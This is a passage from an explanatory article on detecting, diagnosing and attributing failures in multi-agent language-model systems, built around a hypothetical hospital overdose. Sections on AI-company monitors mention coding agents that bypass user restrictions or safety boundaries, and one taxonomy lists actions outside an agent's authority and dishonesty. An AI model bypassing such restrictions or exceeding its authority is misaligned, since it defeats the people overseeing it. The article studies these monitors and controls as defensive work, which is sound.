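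False alarms also wear people out. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, and note that analysts there face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. They add that reviewing an agent's work takes knowledge of the field as well as skill in sorting alerts. The hospital would therefore need pharmacists for this work, and they are harder to find than general reviewers.

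### Warn, pause, undo or stop

Even a correct alarm helps only if the response to it does more good than harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare two effects. An intervention rescues some share r of the runs that would have failed, and spoils some share d of those that would have succeeded. (Here r is the share rescued, which is lower than recall if some detected failures are beyond repair.) With a failure rate of p, the success rate changes by

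pr − (1 − p)d

so intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d).

One monitor predicted agents' failures with an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the agent's input. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, neither response improved the success rate of any of the three agents tested. The MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. For all three agents, undoing the action did slightly less harm than adding a warning.

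The interventions helped in a simulated household where agents nearly always failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, they rescued about 12% of failing runs and spoiled about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, warnings raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The monitor's high AUC was measured across a mix of tasks, so it may partly reflect differences in task difficulty, which would help to explain why acting on its predictions helped so little.

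If 1% of the hospital's orders fail and an intervention rescues 60% of those, it must spoil fewer than 0.6% of the good orders to prevent more failures than it causes. Automatically stopping every flagged order would cancel 5% of the good orders. Pausing flagged orders until a pharmacist reviews them would delay the same 5% but spoil very few, so pausing is the better default.

Stopping works better when the system can try again. After a FailFast alarm, a companion program starts a new run and gives the agent the interrupted run's code changes, which it may use or ignore. With a false-alarm limit of 25%, this raised the success rate of the Qwen3.6-27B agent from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens. When the agent restarted without the old changes, the success rate was only 66.8%, partly because more than a quarter of the wrongly stopped runs failed after the restart. Unlike a coding agent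 in a test environment, the ordering agent can't start again without harm if a nurse has already given the drug.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how good an early monitor must be for stopping runs to be worthwhile. When they replayed recorded coding runs with a fixed token budget, stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only if the within-task AUC was about 0.84 to 0.93, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 they had measured. This threshold applies when the goal is to save computation. A hospital that wants to prevent overdoses could accept a weaker monitor, because a missed failure does much more harm there.

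### Setting the threshold

How much more it costs can be turned into a threshold. Let q be the probability that this run is failing, H the harm that intervening would prevent, and C the cost of intervening when nothing is wrong. Intervening is worthwhile if qH is greater than (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (C + H)

If a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary ten-minute pause, the hospital should pause any order with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. For an agent that summarises meetings, a bad summary might be no worse than an unnecessary interruption, in which case the threshold would be 50%.

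If 1% of orders are wrong, an average order's chance of being wrong already equals the hospital's threshold. This supports having a pharmacist approve every order, as the hospital does, and using the monitor to show which orders need a closer look.

H depends on whether the action can be reversed. While the hospital can still cancel an order easily, waiting for one more piece of evidence does little harm, so the threshold for pausing can be higher. The threshold should fall as the irreversible action, giving the drug, approaches. An alarm after the nurse has given the drug may still lead to prompt treatment.

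The formula works only if the monitor's scores are well calibrated. To check this, the hospital would have to compare the scores with the outcomes of its own orders, which would take a long time because failures are rare.

Partnership on AI recommends placing controls before an action, while it runs, and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. For a drug order, the controls could be a rule on the date of the kidney value, a limit on how many orders the agents may change at once, and a model that checks the whole trace before the order goes to the pharmacist.

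### When the monitor has the same weaknesses as the agent

A monitor built on a language model may make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. If the dosing agent ignores the date of a kidney value, a monitor based on the same model may ignore it too and approve the dose. One reason to expect this is that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, as described earlier for redundant components.

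The usual reply is to combine monitors of different kinds, so that they are less likely to err on the same runs. Take two monitors that each catch 90% of failures with 5% false alarms, again with a failure rate of 1%:

| Alarm when | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor raises one, independent errors | 99% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both raise one, independent errors | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |
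| Either or both, identical errors | 90% | 5% | 15% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, the hospital can choose between catching nearly every failure and having mostly real alarms. In practice, the errors will be somewhere between independent and identical, and the hospital can find out how correlated they are only by comparing the monitors' mistakes on the same orders.

Different kinds of monitor miss different failures. A rule that compares two dates can catch an error that a language model overlooks, while a language model can flag an odd combination of drugs for which nobody wrote a rule. A separate monitoring model need not be large. FailFast did no better with a model of 4 billion parameters than with one of 0.6 billion, and Vasudev and colleagues found no gain from one of 14 billion. Both results concern predictors trained on a limited set of past runs, so they may not apply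 to a model that judges a case by reasoning about it.

Combining monitors doesn't help when they all depend on the same bad data. If the feed had labelled Monday's value as Thursday's, the date rule and the language model would both have accepted it. Catching the error would require a separate source, such as the laboratory's own record of when it took the blood sample.

### Coverage and cost at AI companies

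In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. The system uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the agents' tool use and reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. It covers the company's standard internal use (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). Over five months, it examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

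The monitoring system raised about seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can review. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, ten million runs would have produced about 500,000 false alarms. But we can't tell from the number of alerts how many problems the system missed. The system also examined runs only after they had ended, which is useful for finding patterns but may be too late to prevent harm.

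OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. This suits a programmer who knows what they asked for, but a hospital patient can't judge a paused drug order, so that alert would have to go to a pharmacist.

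The accounts give little detail on the resources monitoring requires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to test and secure its research environments and to extend its monitoring to more of its work. In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, but he gave no figure. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google as expecting "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its internal agents.

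Published figures for the cost of running a single monitor vary widely. FailFast adds an estimated 0.1% to 0.6% to the agent's computation. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for violations of its policies, once added 23% to the cost of computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut this to about 1% by screening everything with a check that needs little computation and running a more demanding check only on what the first one flags.

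Suppose that the first check adds 0.5%, the second would add 23% if it ran on every case, and the first flags 2% of cases for the second to examine. The total is then 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or about 1%. This arrangement lowers recall, because the second check never examines a case that the first lets through. If each catches 90% of the failures it examines, together they catch 81%. At 200 orders a day, the hospital could probably afford to run the second check on every order, and the pharmacists' time would cost far more than the computation.

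## Diagnosis: finding the faulty part from the symptoms

An alarm on a drug order warns the pharmacist that something may be wrong, but the repair depends on which part is at fault. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) distinguishes two ways to find the faulty part. Diagnosis from first principles starts with a description of how the system should work and looks for parts whose malfunction would explain what happened. Diagnosis from experience uses knowledge of past failures, such as a rule that a certain symptom comes from a certain component in 90% of cases. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, took this second approach.

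### Reasoning from a model of the system

Reiter's method needs a list of components, a description of how they connect and how each behaves when healthy, and observations of what the system did. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is healthy, at least one is faulty. The method then looks for conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observations.

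Thursday's overdose is a poor illustration because the trace already clears the ordering agent. Suppose that on another order, the message containing the calculated dose is missing from the log. The hospital has two observations:

- The dosing agent also sends the ward a list of patients with weak kidneys. This patient is missing from it, although his kidneys have been weak for months. If the feed and the dosing agent were both healthy, he would be on the list, so {feed, dosing agent} is a conflict set.
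- The order exceeds the drug's maximum dose for any patient, whatever the kidney value. A healthy dosing agent never calculates such a dose, and a healthy ordering agent copies the dose unchanged, so {dosing agent, ordering agent} is a conflict set.

A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set, or a contradiction would remain. Reiter calls a set with this property a hitting set and requires it to be minimal, meaning that removing any member would leave some conflict unexplained. Without this requirement, declaring every component faulty would be a valid diagnosis of any failure.

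| Suspected parts | Explains the list? | Explains the order? | Diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | Yes | No | No |
| Ordering agent | No | Yes | No |
| Dosing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feed and ordering agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dosing agent and any other part | Yes | Yes | No, the dosing agent is enough |

The minimal diagnoses are therefore {dosing agent} and {feed, ordering agent}. The second is minimal because neither part alone explains both observations. The method doesn't rank the two diagnoses. If each part failed independently on 1% of orders, a fault in only the dosing agent would be 99 times as likely as faults in only the feed and the ordering agent.

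The next step is to find an observation that separates them. The hospital could compare the kidney value that the feed delivered with the laboratory's own record. If the value was right, the dosing agent is the only remaining explanation. If it was wrong, the feed is faulty, but a bad kidney value can't explain a dose that exceeds the maximum for any patient. Either the dosing agent or the ordering agent must be faulty too, so the hospital should keep searching even after it finds the fault in the feed.

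A person can check every combination of three components by hand, but 30 components have more than a billion combinations, so Reiter's algorithm works from the conflict sets instead of testing each one. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the algorithm as he described it could miss diagnoses, and published a corrected version with a proof.

### Model-based diagnosis on Deep Space One

NASA tried this kind of diagnosis in flight on its space probe Deep Space One, in an experiment that ran from 17 to 21 May 1999 (*Remote Agent Experiment Validation*). The software, Remote Agent, combined a planner, a program that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone.

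*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how the Remote Agent software handled three of the four failures that scientists simulated. When the camera seemed to be stuck on, the software made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. When an electronics unit seemed to have failed, the software reactivated it. When a sensor seemed to have failed, the software correctly identified the fault as being in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring. A model helps distinguish the two because a failed device often disturbs several readings, while a failed sensor disturbs only its own.

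To use Livingstone, engineers had to describe the spacecraft's components, how they affected one another, and how each could behave, both normally and after a fault. The description was qualitative, so an engineer might state that a valve is open, closed or stuck without giving exact flow rates. But engineers didn't need a separate diagnostic program for every task. According to *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, Livingstone used one model and one reasoning engine for jobs that included recovering from faults and avoiding them.

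In an earlier simulation, Livingstone and its companion programs steered a spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite at least half a dozen failures. Unanticipated bugs in the simulator caused some of them, which suggests that a good model can help with failures its designers never listed. The flight is weaker evidence because it involved only four simulated failures, all chosen by the scientists.

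### Why language-model agents are hard to model

An engineer can describe in a few lines what a healthy valve does. Huo and colleagues point out that a language-model agent may answer the same request in several equally acceptable ways, and that what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. The hospital can write down the formula for the dosing agent, but it will find it much harder to specify when a careful agent should distrust a kidney value that looks normal, or ask for a new blood test because the patient seems to be getting worse.

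Gaps in the system description can hide a fault. If the description omits how a healthy dosing agent behaves, then assuming that the agent is healthy can't contradict any observation. The agent will therefore never appear in a minimal conflict set, and Reiter's method will never identify it as faulty.

Random variation also makes diagnosis harder. A stuck valve will usually still be stuck when an engineer tests it, but a dosing agent that gets one dose in a hundred wrong may get the same order right the next time. It's unclear whether such an agent is faulty. Huo and colleagues add that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect, chance variation in the model's output, conditions in its environment, or some combination.

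A partial model can still narrow the search. The hospital can require that a kidney value be less than 24 hours old, that the order match the calculated dose, and that no dose exceed the maximum. Each broken rule then points to a few parts that may be faulty. Huo and colleagues' AgentRx system automates part of this work. It prompts a language model to write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and passes the results to a judge. But the constraints may be wrong. Reiter's theory assumes the system description is true, so an invented rule could lead the hospital to repair an agent that was working correctly.

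### Classifying failures by pattern

Without a full model, engineers can compare a failure with earlier ones. To do this systematically, they need a taxonomy of defined failure types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) provides one for multi-agent systems. According to a summary by Huo and colleagues, it identifies 14 types of failure across more than 1,600 traces and finds that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If that also holds for the hospital, replacing the dosing agent's language model would leave many of its failures in place.

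Huo and colleagues cite two similar studies of coding agents. One examined 120 runs and found recurring patterns such as incoherent reasoning, ignored tool results, and repeated actions. The other examined about 10,000 runs and found that a badly specified plan did more damage than having no plan. Such patterns suggest where to look, but they don't prove a cause. For example, an agent may repeat an action because it has no stopping rule, or because a tool keeps returning the same misleading result.

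#### The Sentry underwater vehicle

A taxonomy from robotics starts with missions in the field. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed written reports on 445 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous vehicle that scientists use to explore the deep sea. They describe each failure in three ways:

- its cause, which is hardware, software, the environment or human error;
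- its condition, which includes whether it was constant or intermittent and what else was happening before, during or after it;
- its effect, which is an aborted mission, a departure from the expected behaviour, or a gradual deterioration that hasn't yet changed the behaviour.

At least one failure occurred in 192 deployments (43%), but only 24 missions (5.4%) ended early. The other 168 departed from the plan but still achieved their main goals, so recording only whether missions were completed would have hidden most of the faults. Hardware was the most common cause, but it did not account for a majority of failures. Most failures were intermittent, which makes them harder to find by inspecting the vehicle afterwards.

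The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, to label the reports. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations, or 68%. The researchers reviewed only the other 123, which they settled by hand, so a mistake that both models made would have stayed in the data. The models also applied different definitions of failure. When they disagreed about whether a mission had failed, GPT-4o always called it a failure, while Claude called it a success despite a problem along the way.

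The labelling also assigned each failure only one of the four causes, so it would poorly describe Thursday's overdose, which had more than one.

#### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues allow one incident to involve several kinds of failure at once. They divide failures into four levels, which apply to Thursday's overdose roughly as follows:

| Level | Typical failures | Thursday's overdose |
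|---|---|---|
| Technical component | Wrong prediction, failed retrieval, broken tool | The feed delivered Monday's value |
| Operational loop | Skipped check, endless retries, late request for help | The dosing agent didn't check the date |
| Agent conduct | Action outside the agent's authority, dishonesty, breach of privacy | None |
| Network and governance | Information lost in handoffs, agents that fail together, weak oversight | The pharmacist approved the order, perhaps without seeing the date |

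Each level needs a different repair. A check on the source data would address the fault in the feed, and a rule that blocks the calculation until someone has confirmed the date would address the fault in the loop. Restricting the dosing agent's permissions wouldn't have helped on Thursday, because no agent exceeded its authority.

Pan and colleagues also provide a table that links failure types to their usual causes and visible signs. For example, a burst of tool errors and unusually long runs suggest a fault in a tool or its environment. A critical fact that disappears between one agent and the next suggests a bad handoff. The framework is a proposal and gives no frequencies, so it can suggest possible causes to check, but not the order in which to check them. The Sentry data could help set priorities for that vehicle, but they are of little use for a hospital.

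#### Building a taxonomy from local failures

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends building a taxonomy of failures from the traces of the system in use. A reviewer reads about 100 traces from beginning to end and takes notes before choosing any categories. The sample should include apparent successes whose results nobody checked. The reviewer then groups the notes into roughly five to ten failure types, chosen so that each needs a different investigation.

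In her monograph, Stephanie Jarmak reports that an early taxonomy for her own agents omitted the failures that turned out to be most common in their traces. She concedes that the evidence for the procedure is limited and that nobody has tested whether 100 runs is the right sample size. A failure type that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, so the first version of a taxonomy will probably miss some rare but serious failures.

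### Faults between components

Some systems fail even though no single part is broken. On Sentry's 510th dive, a methane sensor mounted on the vehicle's recovery hook caused uneven drag, which made the vehicle hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. It completed the planned depths but wandered off its survey lines, so the team limited its speed on later dives. Thierauf and Scheutz also describe how two sonar devices can disturb each other when their signals coincide, a fault that testing each device separately would not reveal.

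Reiter's method can find such a fault only if the model allows for it. He illustrates the method with a small circuit that adds binary numbers. Any of its five gates can be faulty, but he assumes the wires between them always work. If a wire broke, the method would wrongly identify one or more healthy gates as faulty. An engineer can prevent this by listing each wire as a component. The hospital could do the same with the messages between its agents and the screen where the pharmacist reads the order.

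Connections between people and machines are harder to describe because people adapt to the machine. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) model the person and the machine as cycles of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where one passes something to the other and ask how that exchange could fail.

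The paper's example is an invented air traffic control system in which an AI recommends a new landing order after an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. If the AI repeatedly gives recommendations that the controller can't understand in time, this fault can lead to opposite human errors. The controller may ignore the AI even when it is right, which the paper calls disuse, or follow its advice without understanding it, which the paper calls misuse.

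Larwood and colleagues trace the problem to two possible sources. The traffic data may lie at the edge of what the AI can handle, or small changes in the data may keep altering the recommended order. Retraining the controller would fix neither. The example shows how to carry out the analysis, but the paper doesn't test whether this method finds more faults than others.

"The pharmacist made a mistake" would be a poor diagnosis at the hospital for the same reason. The remedy depends on why the pharmacist approved the order, and could be a screen that shows the date, a change in how pharmacists check orders, or more staff. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept recommendations. If pharmacists approve nearly every order within two seconds, the hospital has reason to suspect the check is not working, regardless of who was on duty that Thursday.

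### Leaving a diagnosis unresolved

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one diagnosis. In the case with the missing message, if the laboratory has deleted its record, nobody can tell whether the feed's value was right, so both diagnoses remain possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises leaving the cause unresolved when the trace doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

Forcing reviewers to choose a cause when they are unsure can distort the statistics that guide repairs. Suppose the hospital reviews 100 failures that each had one cause. It traces 40 to the dosing agent and 20 to the feed, and can't decide between the two in the remaining 40. If reviewers blame the dosing agent whenever they are unsure, it will seem to cause 80% of the failures. Its actual share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the feed's from 20% to 60%, so the feed could be the more common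 cause.

Keeping several explanations open also makes it easier to correct a wrong one. The version of Livingstone on Deep Space One tracked a single hypothesis about the spacecraft's state. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, its successor, Livingstone2, tracks several.

An unresolved diagnosis can show which observation is needed to settle it. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a sensor that always stops partway through a dive. Depth seems to be the cause, but someone may have configured the sensor to switch off after a certain time. The vehicle usually gets deeper as time passes, so reports from ordinary dives may fit both explanations. A long, shallow dive would distinguish them, because only a timer would stop the sensor at that depth.

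Disagreement between reviewers can also reveal problems with how failures are classified. If two experts repeatedly disagree about whether the same cases show bad planning or bad retrieval, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the definitions may depend on information the trace doesn't contain. If they agree on the events but not on the cause, the rule for choosing a cause needs to be more precise. The monograph recommends keeping the original labels when the definitions change, so that later readers can see what changed.

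A hospital can't leave patients at risk while it waits for a better trace, but it can often protect them without knowing for certain which part failed. A rule that blocks outdated kidney values and another that blocks excessive doses are easy enough to introduce together, and they would help protect patients whichever part was at fault.

### When the test apparatus is at fault

A reported failure may also be false, because of a fault in the program that ran the test, the model that judged the answer, or the answer key. This is the same problem as the failed sensor on Deep Space One, but a team that built a test to find faults in a model may not think to check the test itself.

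*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores an agent's trace in ten areas and names the stage responsible for a failure. Before using it to compare five language models on nine tasks, the researchers had to correct several errors in the software that ran the tests. A limit of 4,096 tokens on the judge model's answers cut off its longer evaluations, so they doubled the limit. Another bug could cause all of a model's remaining tasks to be skipped after one had failed.

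The paper doesn't report how much the corrections changed the scores, but a simple example shows how much skipping tasks could lower them. Suppose a model can do all nine tasks except the third. Its score should be 89%. If the program skips the six tasks after the failure and counts them as failed, the score falls to 22%. An engineer who trusted that figure would look for a serious fault in the model. If the task it fails came last, the same bug would have no effect, so changing the order of the tasks is one way to expose it.

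At least one apparent fault of this kind remains in the published results. In a harmless trip-planning task, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91 out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 90, but AgentAudit classified both as "Unsafe_Compliance", which the paper defines as understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out. The task was a control without an attack, so there should have been no such instruction. None of AgentAudit's four behaviour classes fits a model that completes a harmless task, which points to a fault in the classification scheme. Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest average score, was also the judge. Nag and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and a second judge from another company would help to show whether this affected the results.

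A tester can distinguish a fault in the test setup from one in the model by running cases with known results. A correct solution should pass, and a deliberately broken one should fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including a deliberately broken program when testing crash recovery. A program that restarts from the beginning without checking what it has already done should repeat some actions. If the test detects no repeated actions, it is probably wrong.

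The hospital could check its monitor by sending it one order with a correct dose and one with a deliberately wrong dose, in a test environment that can't reach the ward. If the monitor flags the correct order or accepts the wrong one, the hospital should repair the monitor before changing any of the agents. A third order, with an outdated kidney value, would test whether the monitor detects the problem behind Thursday's overdose.

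## Attributing a failure by reading the log

Once the hospital has ruled out a faulty monitor, it can look for the cause of Thursday's overdose in the trace. The safety officer could read the trace, but most research since 2025 has used a language model outside the system to name the responsible agent and the step at which that agent went wrong. Researchers score the model's answers against labels from human experts, using one of two definitions of the right answer.

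### Two definitions of the failure step

Zhang and colleagues start from a failed run in which some agent made a mistake at step t. They imagine replacing that action with a correct one. Every earlier step stays as it was, and the later steps change "to ensure correctness". If the altered run would have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, the condition is

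Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected from step t) = 0

A run can contain several decisive errors, and the right answer is the earliest.

If the later steps are corrected as well, then on a literal reading the answer is always the earliest mistake in the run, even a harmless one, such as a misspelt search that the agent noticed and repeated. Nothing before that mistake was wrong, and after the correction nothing that follows it is wrong either, so the altered run succeeds whenever the task was possible. Zhang and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they also write that not every mistake leads to failure and that annotators have to pick out the most severe ones. But then the labels depend on a judgement of severity that isn't in the formula.

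Chen and colleagues define the failure step as the first one after which every feasible continuation fails:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails

An early mistake doesn't count under this definition as long as the system can still recover from it. Suppose the hospital adds a checking agent whose job is to compare the date of the kidney value with the date of the order:

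| Step | What happens | Can the order still come out right? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The dosing agent accepts Monday's kidney value | Yes, if the checking agent notices |
| 4–8 | The agents calculate the dose and write the order | Yes |
| 9 | The checking agent approves the order, and the system sends it to the ward | No |

For this trace, the correct answer is the dosing agent at step 3 under the 2025 definition, but the checking agent at step 9 under the 2026 definition. A model that answers "step 3" would therefore be right only on the benchmark that uses the 2025 definition.

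The later definition is also hard to apply. A language model might detect an old date at any point before the order goes out, so hardly any failure is strictly inevitable until then. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a mistake as recoverable if a later component has the explicit job of catching it, and they place the failure at the step where that component misses it. The attribution then depends on how roles are assigned. If the hospital had never instructed the checking agent to compare dates, the blame would probably move back to the dosing agent, even though both agents had done exactly the same things.

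The hospital could use both answers for repairs, the first to keep an old value out of the calculation and the second to identify which safeguard didn't work.

### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues also published Who&When, the dataset that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Captain-Agent assembled 126 of these, and their logs have at most ten steps. The remaining system is Magentic-One, whose 58 failures have logs of 5 to 130 steps. The tasks are general questions that require searching the web or reading files, so none resembles a drug order.

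Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or just under half an hour per failure. They spent much of that time checking facts outside the log. For example, if a browsing agent failed to find something, the expert had to visit the website to see whether the information was there.

The experts first divided the logs among themselves and labeled them, each marking between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, and then each checked a colleague's labels. Because only one expert initially labeled each log, the dataset doesn't show how often two experts would have independently chosen the same step.

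### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, all of which use an ordinary language model without special training:

- **Whole log at once.** The model reads the task and the entire log, then names an agent and a step. This is the single evaluator in its simplest form.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and decides whether it contains a mistake. The first "yes" ends the search.
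- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left.

The step-by-step method is less reliable on long logs because a single false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 10% of good steps, the search has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of reaching a mistake at step 9, but only a 5% chance of reaching one at step 30. Binary search requires few decisions, but it can't correct a wrong one. A log of 16 steps requires four decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, all four are right 41% of the time.

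In 2025 tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once gave the best agent accuracy, 53.5%, and reading it step by step gave the best step accuracy, 14.2%. These figures are averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. Choosing a step at random would have given an average step accuracy of 11.6%, and the whole-log method reached only 8.7%. On the longest logs, the step accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

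Zhang and colleagues suggest that the methods are more useful for statistics over many failures than for diagnosing individual failures. In the Magentic-One logs, each method attributed failures to the web-browsing agent most often, as did the experts. This is weak evidence, because a method that attributed every failure to that agent would also have matched the experts' most frequent choice.

### The best results in 2026

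Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated the three methods on all 184 failures with newer models. With GLM-5.2, step accuracy was 17.9% for the whole-log method, 27.2% for the step-by-step method and 31.5% for binary search. The constraint-checking system AgentRx reached 38.6%. Their method, DeFA, identified the right agent in 72.3% of failures and the right step in 52.7%. These appear to be the highest published scores on the full dataset.

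The 14.2% from 2025 gives the 58 long logs as much weight as the 126 short ones. Weighted by the number of failures, it would be about 16.5%, which is a better figure for comparison. The step-by-step method therefore gained about 11 points from 2025 to 2026, probably in large part because the model was better. DeFA scored another 25 points higher. With 184 failures, its 52.7% has a margin of error of about seven points, but it beat the seven other methods by at least 7.6 points with each of three language models.

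### Tracing information through a graph

DeFA is one of a group of methods that treat the log as a graph, not just a sequence. Each step is a node, and a link connects two steps when the later one uses something from the earlier one, such as a tool's result or a number in a calculation. A language model marks suspicious steps, then traces the links back to where the bad information came from and forward to what it affected. In a final call, the model compares the candidates and picks one. When a log is long, the model reads one segment in full and summaries of the others.

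In an example from Who&When, the agents had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten lists. At step 12, the browsing agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, an assistant agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The links from the wrong answer lead back to step 16, where the assistant had the correct information but misused it. The experts also chose step 16 as the source of the failure.

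For Thursday's order, such a graph would connect Monday's kidney value to the dose and the dose to the order, showing that the ordering agent only copied a number. But DeFA still couldn't attribute the failure to the laboratory feed unless the log listed the feed as an actor.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by giving them to a program that turns lessons from past runs into instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher when the program had the diagnoses than when it didn't. This result is more practical than a benchmark score because people usually attribute a failure in order to fix it.

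GraphTracer, an earlier system, also traced failures through a graph of the information each step depended on. Chen and colleagues report that special training let its small model outperform larger ones.

### Models trained for attribution

Training a model to attribute failures requires many labelled examples. If each label takes an expert half an hour, 10,000 labels would take 5,000 hours. According to Deng and colleagues, the AgenTracer system creates its examples automatically, by injecting faults into runs and by replaying failures with changes. Other researchers wanted to include the trained model in a comparison in 2026, but its developers hadn't released it, so outsiders have had little chance to check its results.

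*StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert the text of each step into numbers. A separate, cheaper model then scores how anomalous each step is, based on how the steps change over time and the step's position in the log, with more weight on early steps. The paper reports that this method has better step accuracy on Who&When than methods that ask a language model to identify the faulty step, and that it costs much less to run.

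Using the position of a step is risky, because a model can learn where mistakes usually occur without learning to recognise them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) measures the accuracy of crude rules on Who&When. Always choosing the first step is correct for 15.9% of the short logs, while always choosing the last is correct for 12.1% of the long ones, compared with 4.2% for random guessing on the long logs.

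The paper also tests a simple score that counts error messages, repetition and drift away from the task. On the long logs, the score and GPT-4o each found the right step 17.2% of the time, but the score named the right agent more often (65.5% against 50.0%). There are only 58 long logs, so 17.2% means ten correct answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 28%. On the short logs, GPT-4o was clearly better (30.2% against 12.7%). A hospital considering a trained model should ask to see it compared with rules like these, because the hospital's own agents may go wrong at different points in a run.

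*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a much larger training dataset with 12,326 failures. The dataset's makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed, so the position of the decisive error is known without asking an expert. *ReCast* uses the 6,257 text-only runs for training and testing. It puts all runs of the same task in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't score well by recognising a task it was trained on.

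Methods do far better on this data. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of cases, and even the whole-log method found it in 69.7%. This may be because the labels are more trustworthy, or because an injected error stands out in a run that was otherwise going well. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The labels also define the right step as the one where the error entered, even if a later agent should have caught it.

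### What happens inside the model

A model that attributes a failure to the wrong step may still represent the right one internally. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

As a model reads a log, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Zheng and colleagues took these numbers at the last token of each step, at two points in every layer. For each point, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that scores a step by multiplying the numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

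The probes identified the right step much more often than the models' own answers did. On the short logs, Qwen 7B's answers were right in 14.3% of cases with the best of three prompting methods, while a probe on the same model was right in 47.6%. On the long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

A procedure called grafting is meant to close the gap by changing the model's computation while it answers. It uses attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier part of the text influences the current position. Heads that direct most of their attention to the failing step are called locators, and those that contribute most to the number the model writes are called writers. The software takes a vote among up to five locators to choose a step, then pushes the writers towards that step's number. Grafting raised step accuracy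 above the best prompting result for all seven models on both kinds of log. For Qwen 7B on the short logs, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2%.

The experiment shows that the models' internal numbers contain useful information about the failing step, but it is less clear whether the models had already identified that step. The probes learned from labelled failures and the prompted models did not, which may explain some of the gap between them. A probe can also use the position of a step or the style of its text. Grafting has a similar problem, because the researchers used labels to choose the locators. If they chose the best point in the network by looking at the test cases, the probe scores are somewhat too high.

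The same study contains a result that matters more to someone choosing a tool today. It also asked large commercial models for the failing step, without any probes:

| Model | Step accuracy, short logs | Step accuracy, long logs | Agent accuracy, long logs |
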